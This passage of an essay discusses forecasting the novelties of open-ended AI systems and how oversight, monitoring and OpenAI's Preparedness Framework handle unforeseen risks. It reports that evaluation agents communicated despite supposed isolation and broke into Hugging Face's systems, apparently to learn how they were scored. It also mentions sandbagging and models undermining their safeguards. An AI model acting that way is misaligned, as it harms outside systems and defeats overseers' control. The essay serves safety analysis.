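The standard deviation is large compared with the average, and longer runs don't reduce that ratio much. Early luck has a lasting effect because a run that happens to draw many new colors at first has more new colors to draw from later. But each run eventually settles into its own steady pattern. Someone who has counted 150 colors in 10,000 draws can expect about 1,500 after a million draws, and this forecast will be much better than one made before the first draw.

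Tria, Loreto and colleagues compared the model with records of human activity, in which the number of different items also grew more slowly than the total. The growth exponent, which corresponds to ν/ρ, was 0.45 for words in a collection of books, 0.56 for artists on a music website, 0.77 for edits to Wikipedia pages and 0.78 for tags on a bookmarking site. A hundred times as much activity produces about 8 times as many different items when the exponent is 0.45, and about 36 times as many when it is 0.78.

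This could help people plan how to oversee an AI system. If a new version works a hundred times as fast and its exponent is 0.78, reviewers should expect roughly 36 times as many new things in the same period. Novelties in the records also tended to cluster by topic, so reviewers should look for related ones after a surprise. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) extends the model to unbroken runs of novelties, which would matter to reviewers who can handle only a few at a time.

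The forecast has serious limits, though. The model counts every novelty equally, even though one new pathogen matters more than a thousand new songs. The records describe people, and an AI's exponent might be different. The forecast also assumes that ρ and ν stay the same, but a jump like the one Clune described would change them and make past counts a poor guide.

We can sometimes also forecast which novelties will appear. Patents carry codes for the technologies they involve, and two codes appearing together for the first time count as a new combination. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of such combinations in the language of earlier patents. This is encouraging for inventions that combine known technologies, but the method can't forecast a technology that doesn't have a code yet, which is the kind of novelty most likely to be missing from an advance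 list.

### Keeping people able to follow and intervene

Hughes and colleagues accept that people won't foresee everything an open-ended system produces. Most of their safety proposals would instead help people understand and respond to new artifacts as they appear.

They want the system to remain learnable for people, because people can't oversee a system they don't understand. Researchers could develop tools that explain the system's inner workings and improve as it does, or they could design the system to teach its observers. Either would be difficult, because the explanations would have to keep up with whatever the system discovers. A superhuman system might still produce things that people can't learn from, in which case its developers could slow it down or stop it.

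People also need to be able to steer the system. Developers can redirect an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by changing its reward, but an open-ended system may have no clear objective to change. People could instead rate what it produces, so that it explores more in the directions they prefer. This would make the system more useful as well as safer. Without guidance, a system that explores all possible proteins might spend years on useless ones. But Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to steer a system toward an objective effectively while keeping it open-ended.

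They add that a steerable system should bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to people's attention. An obvious approach is an alarm that sounds whenever an artifact is hard to predict, but its threshold is difficult to choose. If the research student with the 96-question quizzes keeps up with the papers, she gets 48 answers wrong every time, so an alarm set at 60 wrong answers would never sound, although every paper contains something new. If she stopped after the first paper, she would get 72 wrong on the third and 84 on the fourth, and the alarm would sound for every paper from the third on. In either case, the alarm wouldn't help her find the one paper that matters. A useful alarm has to depend on possible harm as well as surprise, so someone still has to decide which kinds of harm to look for.

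Hughes and colleagues want oversight to adapt as new problems appear, and ideally to get stronger by dealing with them. Sheth and colleagues suggest using monitors that need little compute to check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable ones. They also suggest open-ended overseers that develop alongside the system.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% to computing costs. Once developers are using the best monitor they have, they may well have to choose between running the system faster and checking it more thoroughly. Sheth and colleagues go further, claiming that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety always makes the third worse. This is too strong, because someone might invent a better monitor that costs no more than the old one.

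An open-ended overseer could also miss something simple. Hughes and colleagues warn that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage, based on the superhuman Go programs that amateurs learned to beat. An opponent trained specifically to find weaknesses exposed gaps that self-play had left.

The same could happen when an overseer searches for an AI system's failures. The overseer might find a thousand new and instructive failures and still miss an easy one because it never looked for that kind. A long record of discoveries shows that the overseer is good at finding problems, but not that few remain. Developers should therefore also use people or programs whose only job is to break the system, though a weakness could still exist even if they find none.

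Hughes and colleagues also point out that a system can be unsafe even when every part of it is safe. In financial markets, for example, trading programs can react to each other and cause a sudden crash. Hughes and colleagues advise governments to respond rapidly to new artifacts, and to balance the need to learn more about a technology against the risk of letting a harmful one become entrenched. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980: a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, it may be too widespread to change. Responding afterward works for harms that people can repair, but irreparable harms require limits that are already in place.

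### A safety framework and the risks it doesn't name

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them. One example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026 while preparing a new version.

The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition covers harm from a capability that nobody has thought of, but most of the specific safeguards depend on three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, and if it reaches "Critical", also during development.

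This can work well for a risk the framework names. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not need to predict which flaws Astra would find in order to assign the level.

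OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with other risks mainly by giving the company a way to add them. To be tracked, a capability must pose a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework also has research categories for risks that don't yet meet these criteria, such as a model hiding its abilities during tests or undermining its own safeguards.

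The research categories are a sensible place for a risk that someone has thought of but can't measure yet. They don't help with a risk from an unexpected capability until somebody notices the capability, because people have to describe how a risk could lead to harm before they can call it plausible, and design a test before they can measure it.

The list can also get shorter. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it introduced this version. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, includes harmful manipulation alongside cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A risk can therefore be missing from one of the company's lists because the company decided to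 handle it elsewhere, not because it was hard to foresee.

In July 2026, the framework faced a practical test when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

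Hardly anyone could have predicted that particular course of events, including the target, the number of agents and their apparent motive, but the general kind of event was foreseeable. The agents were being tested on their ability to attack computer systems, and researchers already knew that AI systems sometimes pursue a high score in ways nobody intended. There is also evidence of foresight from before the event. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the framework prominently included risks from misaligned models used inside the company, and called the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate.

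The break-in is therefore weak evidence that people can't list what AI might do. It is better evidence that naming a risk doesn't protect anyone unless the safeguards work. It also shows a problem with waiting for test results before deciding which safeguards a model needs, because this harm happened during a test.

OpenAI responded mostly with general barriers. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk, and describes plans to secure the company's research environments and expand its monitoring of models' reasoning. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Tighter network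 access can stop an agent from reaching an outside system, whatever its target or reason.

A framework could treat unnamed risks in the same way. It could require every test to stop if an agent reaches any system outside the test, and not resume until someone has investigated. The company would have to define "outside" carefully and detect breaches quickly. But it could write the rule without knowing what an agent would try to do, and the rule would apply even if the agent used a capability that wasn't on any list.
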